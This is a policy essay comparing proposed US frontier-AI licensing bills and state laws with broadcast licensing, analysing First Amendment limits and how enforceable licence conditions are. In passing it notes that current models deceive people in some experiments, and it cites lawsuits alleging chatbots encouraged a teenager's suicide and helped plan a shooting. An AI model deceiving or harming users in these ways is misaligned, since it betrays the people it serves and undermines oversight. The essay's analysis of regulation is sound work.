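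People who favour private verifiers argue that the necessary tests do not exist yet. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says the best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, that depend on whatever access companies grant them. Licensing these groups as verifiers would give them a right to access. In June, OpenAI also proposed private assessors, along with a requirement for government approval before release. In comments on that plan, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replied that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might be faster and more independent. It also warned that any approval requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to test each new model. Understaffed officials would have to choose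 between delaying models and approving them without review.

NetChoice, a trade association, objected that audits and compulsory data sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Trahan's November revision changed the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and added the risk of AI systems improving themselves to its list of catastrophic dangers, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte, whose office had promoted a uniform national standard in July to prevent a patchwork of state rules, has not formally joined the revised bill. Bullock had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws. In September, ARI (2026), with Consumer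 Reports, Common Cause and other groups, asked the Senate to preserve state laws and to let the government, not companies, set binding standards. The revised bill meets the first demand but not the second, since it contains no binding federal safety standards.

#### A permit to train

The Sanders and Casar bill, H.R. 10538, is the only one of the four that would license development. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from building it. Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new department had staff and rules, and after that a company would need a charter. The company would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before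 release, so the bill has the same two gates as *Certified Safe*. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, a company would also have to give the department full access to its computers and buildings.

The pause would initially cover systems trained using at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twice that many, so the threshold would cover many models no longer considered advanced. The department could adjust the threshold later. The bill also bans traits that its sponsors regard as precursors of superintelligence, including the capacity to deceive people. A test for this capacity could be very hard to write, because current models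 already deceive people in some experiments.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but preferred a more measured approach.

#### Who has to go to court

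A licence puts the burden of going to court on the applicant. If an agency refuses permission, the company can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but its model stays off the market during the case. The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, put that burden on the government instead. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a federal or state attorney general could ask a court to block it. Requiring a court order protects the company from an official with a grudge, but it is a slow way to stop a model that anyone can copy. Some members of the House wanted a faster emergency power. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill under which the government could shut down or restrict a risky model without having licensed it.

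None of these bills was close to becoming law in early December. Eleven AI bills had passed a House committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). All of them lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough to pass a bill in the House but well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a Trump veto.

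Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than new ones. But the waiting period would slow the leading company most, and Anthropic was in or near the lead when Amodei proposed it.

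### State laws that impose duties without a licence

After the governor of California vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, state legislators turned from liability to transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this shift while the new bills were still pending. Three states have since passed laws on frontier models, none of which requires a developer to get approval.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents, generally within 15 days. It also protects employees who reveal dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will make it the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

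The strictest duties in California and New York apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause the deaths, injuries or damage, which leaves out harm that accumulates gradually.

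California also lets each developer write the framework that it must then follow. British broadcasters similarly described their own plans for children's television after 2003, and their spending on it collapsed. AI companies have stronger reasons to care about safety than ITV had to make children's programmes, since a disaster could ruin them. But a company under commercial pressure can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state. In November, California lawmakers were already considering proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories.

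### Safety conditions and public-benefit conditions

Nearly all the conditions described so far are meant to prevent harm. They resemble the conditions on a chemical plant more than a broadcaster's duty to provide a service. Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, has looked to spectrum licences as a model for wider duties, but none of the four federal bills would make providing a service the main condition of permission. Similar ideas have appeared elsewhere.

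| Wider public benefit | Nearest proposal or rule for AI | Is it a condition of training or releasing a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Access for people who could not otherwise afford it | A public computing cluster under SB 53 | No, the state would provide it |
| Payment towards public goods | The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal that AI companies pledge to share extreme profits | No, companies would sign up voluntarily |
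| Protection of children | The limits in the Blumenthal and Hawley framework | No, the senators listed them apart from the licence |
| Political neutrality | Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" | No, it applies to models that federal agencies buy |

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* presents California's computing cluster as a way to open AI research to more people. An access condition has the same aim, but here taxpayers would pay for the machines. In the clearest access condition of 2026, the government instead asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few partners. Nothing in the table corresponds to the local service duties that gave American regulators so much trouble. A model available everywhere has no obvious community of licence, though a legislator could ask for service in minority languages or help for local newspapers.

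China attaches content conditions to the release of AI. Since August 2023 its rules have required companies to undergo a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion, and the service must uphold "core socialist values". The nearest equivalent in the United States is Trump's order on neutrality, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and free of ideological bias. A developer that refuses to comply can still sell its model to other customers.

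## Whether the legal basis for broadcast conditions extends to AI

A federal agency can require a politically neutral model when it buys one. If Congress made neutrality a condition of a licence that every developer needed, developers would sue under the First Amendment. The government would then have to explain why AI companies deserve less protection than newspapers. Since 1943, the Supreme Court has justified giving broadcasters less protection by pointing to the scarcity of broadcast frequencies.

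### The scarcity rationale and its critics

The Court built the argument in the network case of 1943 and extended it in *Red Lion* in 1969:

1. More people want to broadcast than there are frequencies.
2. If they all transmitted, nobody could hear anything, so the government must choose who may broadcast.
3. An applicant it turns away has lost no constitutional right, and the one it chooses has no right to keep everyone else off the frequency.
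4. Technical criteria cannot settle the choice when several applicants are qualified.
5. The government may therefore consider the service each would provide, and may require the winner to carry other people's views.

Critics find it easiest to attack the claim that officials have to look at programmes. ITIF's *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements*, filed in the dispute over ABC's *The View*, point out that the FCC has assigned frequencies by auction and by lottery without considering content. Unlicensed devices share other frequencies under purely technical rules. A defender could reply that a seller may still attach duties to what it sells, as a city does when it auctions land for housing. But the Constitution restricts duties about speech more than duties about housing. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona town's sign rules because they varied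 with a sign's message, even though space for signs is also limited.

Coase objected that other resources are scarce too, and those include paper, ink and printing presses. Spectrum is unusual because two stations on the same frequency can disrupt each other's signals, while newspapers do not interfere with each other in this way. But interference justifies only rules that keep stations apart, not public interest obligations.

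Americans also have far more to watch and hear than they did in 1969, as the FCC argued when it dropped the fairness doctrine. ITIF adds that a typical reader in 1791, when the First Amendment took effect, could get only one or two newspapers, and Congress did not make them give candidates equal space. The growth of other media weakens the case for making each station air every side, although it does not create more frequencies. Justice Clarence Thomas has criticised the "doctrinal incoherence" of the scarcity cases. The Court has never overruled them, but it has repeatedly refused to apply them to other media.

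### Newspapers, cable and the internet

*Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) concerned a Florida law that let candidates reply in newspapers that had attacked them. The law's supporters argued that newspapers had become so few and so expensive to start that the public could no longer answer them. The Court described this argument at length but unanimously struck down the law because it interfered with editors' decisions about what to print.

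In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), cable companies challenged a law that made them carry local television stations. The Supreme Court refused to apply the broadcast precedents because cable has no interference problem, and held that market failure alone was not enough reason to apply them. But the law did not depend on what the stations said, so the Court used a less strict test than it uses for rules about content. It upheld the law five to four in 1997, partly because a cable company controlled the wire into the home and could cut off competing stations.

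*Reno v. ACLU* (1997) extended full First Amendment protection to the internet. In 1978 the Court had allowed the FCC to restrict indecent broadcasts because broadcasting is pervasive and easily reaches children, a separate ground from scarcity. In *Reno* it found that people seldom come across indecent material online by accident. Chatbot users are in much the same position, because they have to type a question.

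### Chips, electricity and money

Frontier developers compete for advanced chips, electricity and enormous amounts of capital, but two companies can train models at the same time without interfering with each other, and chip makers can ration their products by price. An argument based on the capital required is essentially the one that failed in *Tornillo*, that starting a newspaper was too expensive for most people.

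Electricity is a closer match to broadcast spectrum, because a grid has limited capacity and somebody must decide who connects first. A regulator could reasonably require a data centre to reduce its demand in an emergency. But limited grid capacity does not justify rules about a model's opinions, since the opinions a model expresses have little effect on how much electricity it uses.

*Turner* is a more useful precedent than *Red Lion* for a concentrated AI market. If a few developers controlled the systems through which most people found information, and used them to shut out competitors, Congress might require equal access regardless of the content of anyone's speech. It would need evidence that competitors were being shut out, and the rule could not favour particular views.

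### Duties that rest on danger

Governments license explosives and medicines because they can hurt people, and the same reason could support an AI licence. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The attorney general accuses the company of spurring young people to violence, an argument that does not depend on any shortage.

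The danger a technology poses justifies only duties that reduce that danger. A developer whose model could help someone attack a power station can fairly be required to guard the model against theft, but that danger doesn't justify making the developer produce educational programmes. The argument from danger is also weaker when the supposed danger lies in ideas. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, and said that free speech principles do not change with each new medium.

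### When a model's output counts as speech

Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether this would hold if a company left the selection to AI, because a human might not have made the expressive choice.

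Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that *Moody* protects a developer's choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. Barthold has since joined NetChoice, which brought the case. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), he said that even the choice of how strongly a chatbot disagrees with its user is expressive. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the panel that some design choices are expressive but many are not, and that the difficulty is telling them apart.

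The best-known case on chatbot output, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, began after a fourteen-year-old, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of intimate exchanges with a chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive information but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She allowed design-defect claims to proceed. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Also in May 2025, a Georgia judge applied the rules for ordinary publishers and rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI, without deciding whether ChatGPT's output was speech.

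In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago (2026) thinks courts should start with the audience's rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post, although it was doubtful that the foreign governments that sent it had speech rights. On this reasoning, a user can have a right to read a chatbot's answer even though the chatbot has no rights. The state could still regulate how a company builds its product, for example by requiring age checks. But Dobson Santiago concedes that design and content are hard to separate when a system holds a lonely teenager's attention through what it says.

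Later disputes have not settled the matter. A federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies in August 2026. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the decision for protecting a platform's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow urged another federal court in October to reject OpenAI's free speech defence. She says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband.

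Even if AI output is speech, the First Amendment does not protect all of it. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity as exceptions. Whether the First Amendment protects model weights is a separate question, because they are numbers that people cannot read as they would a book. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers their status unclear but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court described such protections in 1965, when it struck down Maryland's system for licensing films. The Court said a censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban, and let the film be shown if the court does not promptly agree.

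Courts have not ruled on the conditions below, so the last column is a prediction from these cases.

| Possible licence condition | What it controls | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | Security | Little First Amendment difficulty |
| Test hacking ability before release | Conduct, though failure delays publication | Defensible if the danger is specific and decisions are quick |
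| Block instructions for making a biological weapon | Output | Uncertain, but stronger if the rule is narrow |
| Treat political questions neutrally | The content of answers | Very likely unconstitutional |

In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) sees a First Amendment problem in regulating the documents that set out a model's values. A regulator could therefore find it legally harder to dictate those values than to test whether the finished model can hack a bank.

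### Giving up a right to get a benefit

The government might answer that nobody has to apply for a licence. The rule against unconstitutional conditions limits this argument, because the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could refuse them altogether.

Congress had barred public broadcasting stations that received federal grants from airing editorials. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1984, in the decision whose footnote invited the FCC to reconsider *Red Lion*. Congress can generally decide what its own money buys, but the ban also stopped stations from editorialising with their other money, even if the grants made up only one per cent of their income.

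A neutrality rule is much easier to defend when it applies only to models that federal agencies buy than when it is a licence condition, because the licence would also govern what the developer offered every other customer. A security condition in a licence is easier to defend than a neutrality condition because a company has no free speech right to leave its model weights unguarded.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply chain risk, tested the limits of the government's power as a customer. The company refused to authorise "all lawful uses" of its Claude models for classified work, and in February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that the judge thought the department could simply have stopped using Claude, and that she called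 the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that a California district court ruled for the company again in August. The post summarises an article by law professor Thomas Lee, who opposes giving these companies constitutional rights in government contracts. The retaliation ruling protected Anthropic's own speech and did not decide whether Claude's answers are speech.

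### Compulsory safety reports

A law that makes a company publish information also regulates its speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts may apply.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
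| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

The choice of test often decides the case. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data on twelve topics, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. But he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer*, and saw a "distinct possibility"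 that xAI would eventually win.

The appeal could affect safety reports too. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation. It suggested that the state could still require a company to disclose its existing policies. It also blocked a law that made online businesses assess the risks their products posed to children, even though those assessments went to the state confidentially.

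By this reasoning, the duty in California's SB 53 to publish a safety framework is fairly secure against legal challenge, at least where the company is disclosing a policy it already has, and so is a duty to report the theft of a model. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is more open to challenge, because the company must give an opinion on a disputed subject. A state could argue strongly that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but it would still have to show that the report helps prevent them and that a narrower duty would not be enough.

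Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends transparency laws as letting people make informed decisions about systems that companies otherwise keep secret. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI presented its appeal on 18 November and that the court had not published a decision ten days later.

### How much power a "public interest" test would give

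Congress could tell a new agency to license frontier models whenever this served the public interest, without giving further guidance. Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and judges then check whether the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly. An AI regulator might therefore have some freedom to judge whether a model was safe enough. It could expect much less deference on whether "public interest" also covered jobs, political balance or models that a company used only internally.

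*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned how much power Congress may delegate. Opponents challenged the charges that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, arguing that Congress had handed its taxing power to the FCC. The Court upheld the system six to three because the statute set out a general policy and meaningful limits. Under this reasoning, a broadly worded delegation can be constitutional if the rest of the statute narrows it.

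The broadcast standard gets some of its meaning from provisions on interference, ownership and renewal. An AI test without similar provisions would lack that context, so a court might read it very narrowly or strike it down. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has also required clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance, which could include blocking a leading model. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the dangers, the developers covered and the grounds for refusing a licence.

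### Narrow powers or none

*Comments to the FCC Regarding Empowering Local Broadcast TV Stations*, from the think tank ITIF, argues that the Communications Act imposes the public interest duty on the FCC when it grants a licence, and not on stations afterwards. The Act's section on granting licences supports this reading, but other sections do not. At renewal, the FCC must consider whether the station has served the public interest, and the 1959 amendment refers to broadcasters' obligation to operate in the public interest.

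Speta makes a more moderate case in *The FCC Lacks Authority to Punish Broadcasters for Their Viewpoints*. He accepts that the FCC can regulate ownership and other parts of the industry's structure, but finds that it has no power to punish opinions. The 1943 decision held that the public interest test did not give the agency unlimited power, and the rules upheld in *Red Lion* did not penalise stations for their own views. Speta's reading fits the precedents better than ITIF's. Under his reading, a law could still require children's programmes while forbidding officials to punish a joke about the president.

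Brendan Carr defends a broader duty, and ITIF quotes his complaint that the FCC had come to treat broadcasters like cable channels and podcasts, which have no public interest standard. The station's exclusive frequency is still the best argument for the public trustee model, because the government keeps others off that frequency but does not stop anyone from starting a rival newspaper. However, this argument justifies a fee or a modest service duty much better than it justifies letting officials judge opinions. The November ruling for ABC was based on retaliation, so it left the trustee model in place.

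AI developers receive no comparable exclusive right. Permitting OpenAI to release a model would not prevent Google from releasing one. The trustee argument would be stronger if a developer received free time on a public computing cluster, because the government could ask for some public service in return. Even then, the government could not use that benefit to control everything the developer's models said.

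Canadian governments have more room to justify such duties. The Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression, but section 1 allows reasonable limits that a government can justify in a free and democratic society. Courts ask whether the aim is important, whether the rule serves it, and whether the rule restricts expression no more than reasonably necessary. In 1989 the Supreme Court of Canada applied this test to uphold Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13. A Canadian AI regulator would therefore not need to rely on scarcity, though it would need a clear statutory power and evidence for its rules.

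## Which broadcast lessons carry over to conditions on AI licences

Like a broadcast regulator, an AI regulator would have to decide what to demand, how to check it, and what to do to a company that refuses. The table scores ten broadcast duties on the four tests of whether a condition binds. The scores are judgements, and some cover decades in which enforcement rose and fell.

| Duty | Specific? | Checkable? | Sanction in use? | Outsider with a motive? | Outcome |
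|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the public interest (US, since 1927) | No | No | Rarely | Rivals until 1996, some viewers | Hollowed out, then political pressure |
| Limits on network contracts (US, 1941) | Yes | Yes | Credible threat | A smaller network | Enforced |
| Fairness doctrine (US, 1949 to 1987) | No | With difficulty | Rarely | Organised groups | Hollowed out, with political pressure |
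| Educational children's television (US, since 1996) | Hours only | Hours only | Yes | Campaigners | Enforced to the letter |
| Records of political advertising (US) | Yes | Yes | Mild settlements | Candidates and reporters | Mostly enforced |
| Canadian music on radio (since 1971) | Yes | Yes | Short renewals | Musicians and labels | Enforced, after years of evasion |
| Canadian drama on CTV (from 1979) | Yes | Yes | Short renewal | Unions and producers | Enforced, then softened |
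| Payments by foreign streaming services (Canada, 2024) | Yes | Yes | No | Production funds | Unenforced by late 2026 |
| Regional news on ITV (Britain) | Yes | Yes | Weak, as ITV could leave | Few | Enforced, then reduced |
| Children's television on ITV (2003 to 2017) | No | Plans only | No | Few | Hollowed out |

Specific duties worked much better than vague ones, and the two duties that officials used for political pressure were both vague. But specific duties could still fail, as when the CRTC knew exactly how much each streaming service owed and could not collect it.

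Ten cases can't prove that precision causes success. Regulators tend to write exact rules for things that are easy to count, so a vague duty may have failed because its aim was hard to achieve, and a numerical target might not have helped. American stations met their requirement of three hours of children's programmes a week, but most of the programmes were mediocre.

### Wheeler's case against licensing

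As FCC chairman, Tom Wheeler oversaw more than three million licences, for everything from television to amateur radio. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he argues that this experience is a reason not to license AI developers. Broadcast licences originally came with duties to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but by his account the industry got those duties weakened or removed. He argues that a licence makes its holder rich by keeping competitors out, and that the holder uses the resulting political influence to protect itself.

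The American cases partly support him. Broadcasters lobbied for decades for longer licence terms and protection from rivals, and Congress granted both in 1996. But the limits on network contracts and the online political files both survived lawsuits from the industry. The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine mainly because its leaders had turned against it, while at least some prosperous station owners were happy to keep it.

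Britain fits Wheeler's account less well. ITV won lighter duties when its licences were losing value, because it could credibly threaten to hand them back. Wheeler also wrote almost a year before Brendan Carr took over the FCC, and he does not discuss the danger that a licence gives officials power over its holder.

Wheeler also doubts that licensing would reach everybody who matters. The FCC sends out vehicles with direction-finding equipment to look for pirate radio stations. One that it closed in his time was a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He similarly expects "pirate AI", because anyone can download an open model (one whose developer has published its weights) and adapt it for another purpose.

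Pirate radio is easier to police than unlicensed AI, because a pirate station has to transmit and the FCC can trace it, whereas someone running a downloaded model at home gives off no signal. This difference matters less for the most capable models, which only a few companies can afford to train. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the law can keep track of those companies without a huge expansion of government. He also estimates that the cost of any expensive AI capability falls to about a tenth within a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years. A licence for frontier developers could therefore keep a capability scarce only briefly, though that could give everyone else time to prepare.

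Wheeler wants a new agency to set standards for the effects of AI that would apply to every provider, rather than issue licences. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio interference however its makers designed it. But a standard that banned "harmful effects" would be about as hard to enforce as the public interest standard, because engineers have no instruments for measuring manipulation or unfairness like the ones they use for radio emissions.

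### Large penalties and likely penalties

A company that cares only about money gains by breaking a condition when compliance costs more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Suppose a safety duty would cost a developer $200 million and its licence is worth $20 billion.

| Penalty | Size | Chance | Average cost of a breach | Result of breaking the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
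| Loss of the licence | $20 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $20 million | The company gains $180 million |
| Fine | $500 million | 1 in 2 | $250 million | The company loses $50 million |

The fine is one-fortieth the size of the loss from revocation, yet only the fine makes compliance worthwhile. The threat of revocation would do so only if the chance of losing the licence rose above 1 in 100. Real companies are more cautious than this calculation implies, because directors give ruin more weight than its average cost. The regulator may also require a fined company to carry out the duty afterwards, in which case the breach only postpones the $200 million expense.

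ABC's dispute with the FCC suggests that a regulator can extract favours with a threat it is unlikely to carry out. This developer would gain by agreeing to any demand that cost less than $20 million, such as changing how its model answers questions about the president. A regulator whose only penalty is revocation would therefore struggle to enforce an expensive safety duty, but could easily obtain a cheap political concession.

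Regulators understandably avoid revoking licences, because they have to prove their case at a long hearing and judges look closely at a decision that destroys a business. Critics consider the sanction "a toothless bear", according to the law firm Foster Garvey. Most owners who lost a licence had deceived the FCC or broken technical rules. Suhr's *Broadcast License Revocation Fact Check* cites an exception, Don Burden, whose stations slanted their news towards a favoured candidate without reporting anything false. A much more typical penalty is the $6,000 that a Mississippi FM station paid over an unauthorised transfer of shares, according to Lerman Senter's *Recent FCC Enforcement Actions*.

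An AI regulator would probably be even more reluctant than a broadcast regulator to revoke a licence. Listeners who lose a station can usually tune to another, but a hospital or bank may have built its systems around one company's model.

Congress can make a severe penalty more likely by having it apply automatically instead of leaving the choice to officials. The FCC's *Forsythe Broadcasting, LLC* (2025) concerns a New Jersey station whose licence FCC staff cancelled under an automatic rule. A licence ends when a station has been off the air for twelve months in a row, unless the FCC grants an exception. An AI law could similarly suspend a developer's permission to release new models automatically if the developer failed to file a required assessment.

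The other remedy is a range of smaller penalties. Under the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. The government could also stop a developer from releasing further models until the developer corrected a violation, and in extreme cases could restrict models already in use. Like a short licence renewal, a ban on the next release hurts the company without cutting off its customers, so officials might actually use it.

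### Rewriting a vague condition

A licence that told a developer to "deploy in the public interest" would fail the first two tests. A checkable version might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

> Before release, an assessor assigned by the regulator must test the model for its ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The assessor must have at least 20 working days of access, use a published method and test the version that customers will get. The developer may release the model only if it scores below the published limits and the assessor's report has been public for five days. Any update that weakens a safeguard requires a new test.

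The regulator chooses the assessor because developers would otherwise look for a lenient one, a problem called "evaluator shopping" in Anthropic's framework. An outsider could check most of this from dates and documents, but a developer could still comply without achieving the aim.

| What the developer does | Why it complies | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model to refuse questions like those in the test | The score is below the limits | The model still answers the same questions in other words |
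| Makes many small improvements after the test | None of them weakens a safeguard | The model gradually becomes more dangerous |
| Uses the model only inside the company | The condition covers only release | Thieves could steal it, or staff could misuse it |
| Gets most of the report withheld as trade secrets | A report is public | Readers can't judge the result |

The last of these is a weakness in OpenAI's proposals too. The Institute for Security and Technology found that developers would decide for themselves what to withhold, under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The institute suggests giving the regulator an uncensored copy and appointing someone to settle disputes over what the public may see.

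A legislator could close each gap by adding a sentence, but companies would look for new gaps. When the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain performance level, Nvidia designed slower chips for China that fell below the limit. Canadian radio stations played their required Canadian songs when few people were listening, and the CRTC took 27 years to require a daytime quota. An AI regulator would need to revise its tests much faster.

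The new wording also leaves out most of what "public interest" might have meant. A developer could pass every test and still sell its model only to the richest customers. Legislators who want wide access have to write a separate condition, such as a set amount of free use for public universities.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments first require AI developers to follow broad principles, then replace these with more specific rules over time. It argues that the risks are poorly understood, that detailed rules soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking, and that officials are better at judging a company's precautions than at designing them. This approach depends on regulators and outside experts watching developers closely. The FCC, by contrast, had a broad principle for decades but seldom looked closely at how stations applied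 it.

One law could combine both approaches by imposing a general duty to manage catastrophic risks, setting exact procedures for testing and reporting, and letting officials block a model only on listed grounds. Even procedures need careful definitions. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but the Institute for Security and Technology observes that four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.

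### Five differences between AI and broadcasting

AI developers don't receive anything like a broadcaster's protected frequency, so the comparison is weaker for conditions that require a public service in return. A licence could still become a privilege if its cost kept newcomers out, as Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking that advantage. Anthropic's framework exempts companies that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion on research. This protects small firms, but a growing firm would face the full cost just as it began to challenge the leaders.

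AI harms may also be irreversible. A new owner can improve a station that neglected local news for eight years, but nobody can undo a pandemic that a model helped to start. This weakens the comparison, because American broadcast regulators relied heavily on judging past conduct at licence renewal. For the most dangerous capabilities, an AI regulator would have to act before the harm occurred, with less evidence.

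Ball notes that developers already update AI models almost weekly, so a licence as long as an American station's could span some 400 updates. Frequent updates are a serious objection to licensing each model, but a weak one to licensing the company. A company licence would resemble a broadcast licence, which covered the station's owner. The FCC never approved individual programmes, and stations changed their schedules all the time. Both Ball and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) want regulation to cover large developers instead of particular models.

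It also matters which company holds the licence. TV Technology's *Gomez to Broadcasters* quotes FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez's reminder that the agency "licenses local broadcast stations, not networks". In the 1940s the FCC had to regulate the networks indirectly, through their contracts with stations. An AI law would create the same difficulty if it licensed the businesses selling chatbots but not the developers whose models they used.

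People can copy model weights, which weakens the comparison considerably. A station that loses its licence and stops transmitting no longer reaches its audience, but a developer that loses its licence can't recall copies of an open or stolen model. Anyone who has the weights can often remove the safeguards with little computing power. Revocation would come too late, so a duty to protect the weights would have to apply as soon as training began.

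Developers also know far more than regulators about what their models can do. Broadcast regulators had a milder form of this problem, since Ofcom relied on ITV's figures to work out what ITV could afford. But anyone with a television could watch the programmes, and the church that challenged WLBT recorded a week of them. No outsider can do that with a model that a company uses only internally, so records matter even more for AI than they did for broadcasting. The FCC found it harder to judge stations after it abolished their programme logs, and an AI regulator without access to test results would know even less.

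### Approval for aircraft and drugs

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei prefers to compare AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Qualified assessors would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei thinks still more powerful systems might need stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear material.

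Aviation certification is a better model than broadcasting for safety conditions on AI licences. Officials check whether a wing will hold before passengers board, and that question has little to do with the manufacturer's opinions. The applicant has to produce the evidence, which helps make up for the regulator's lack of information.

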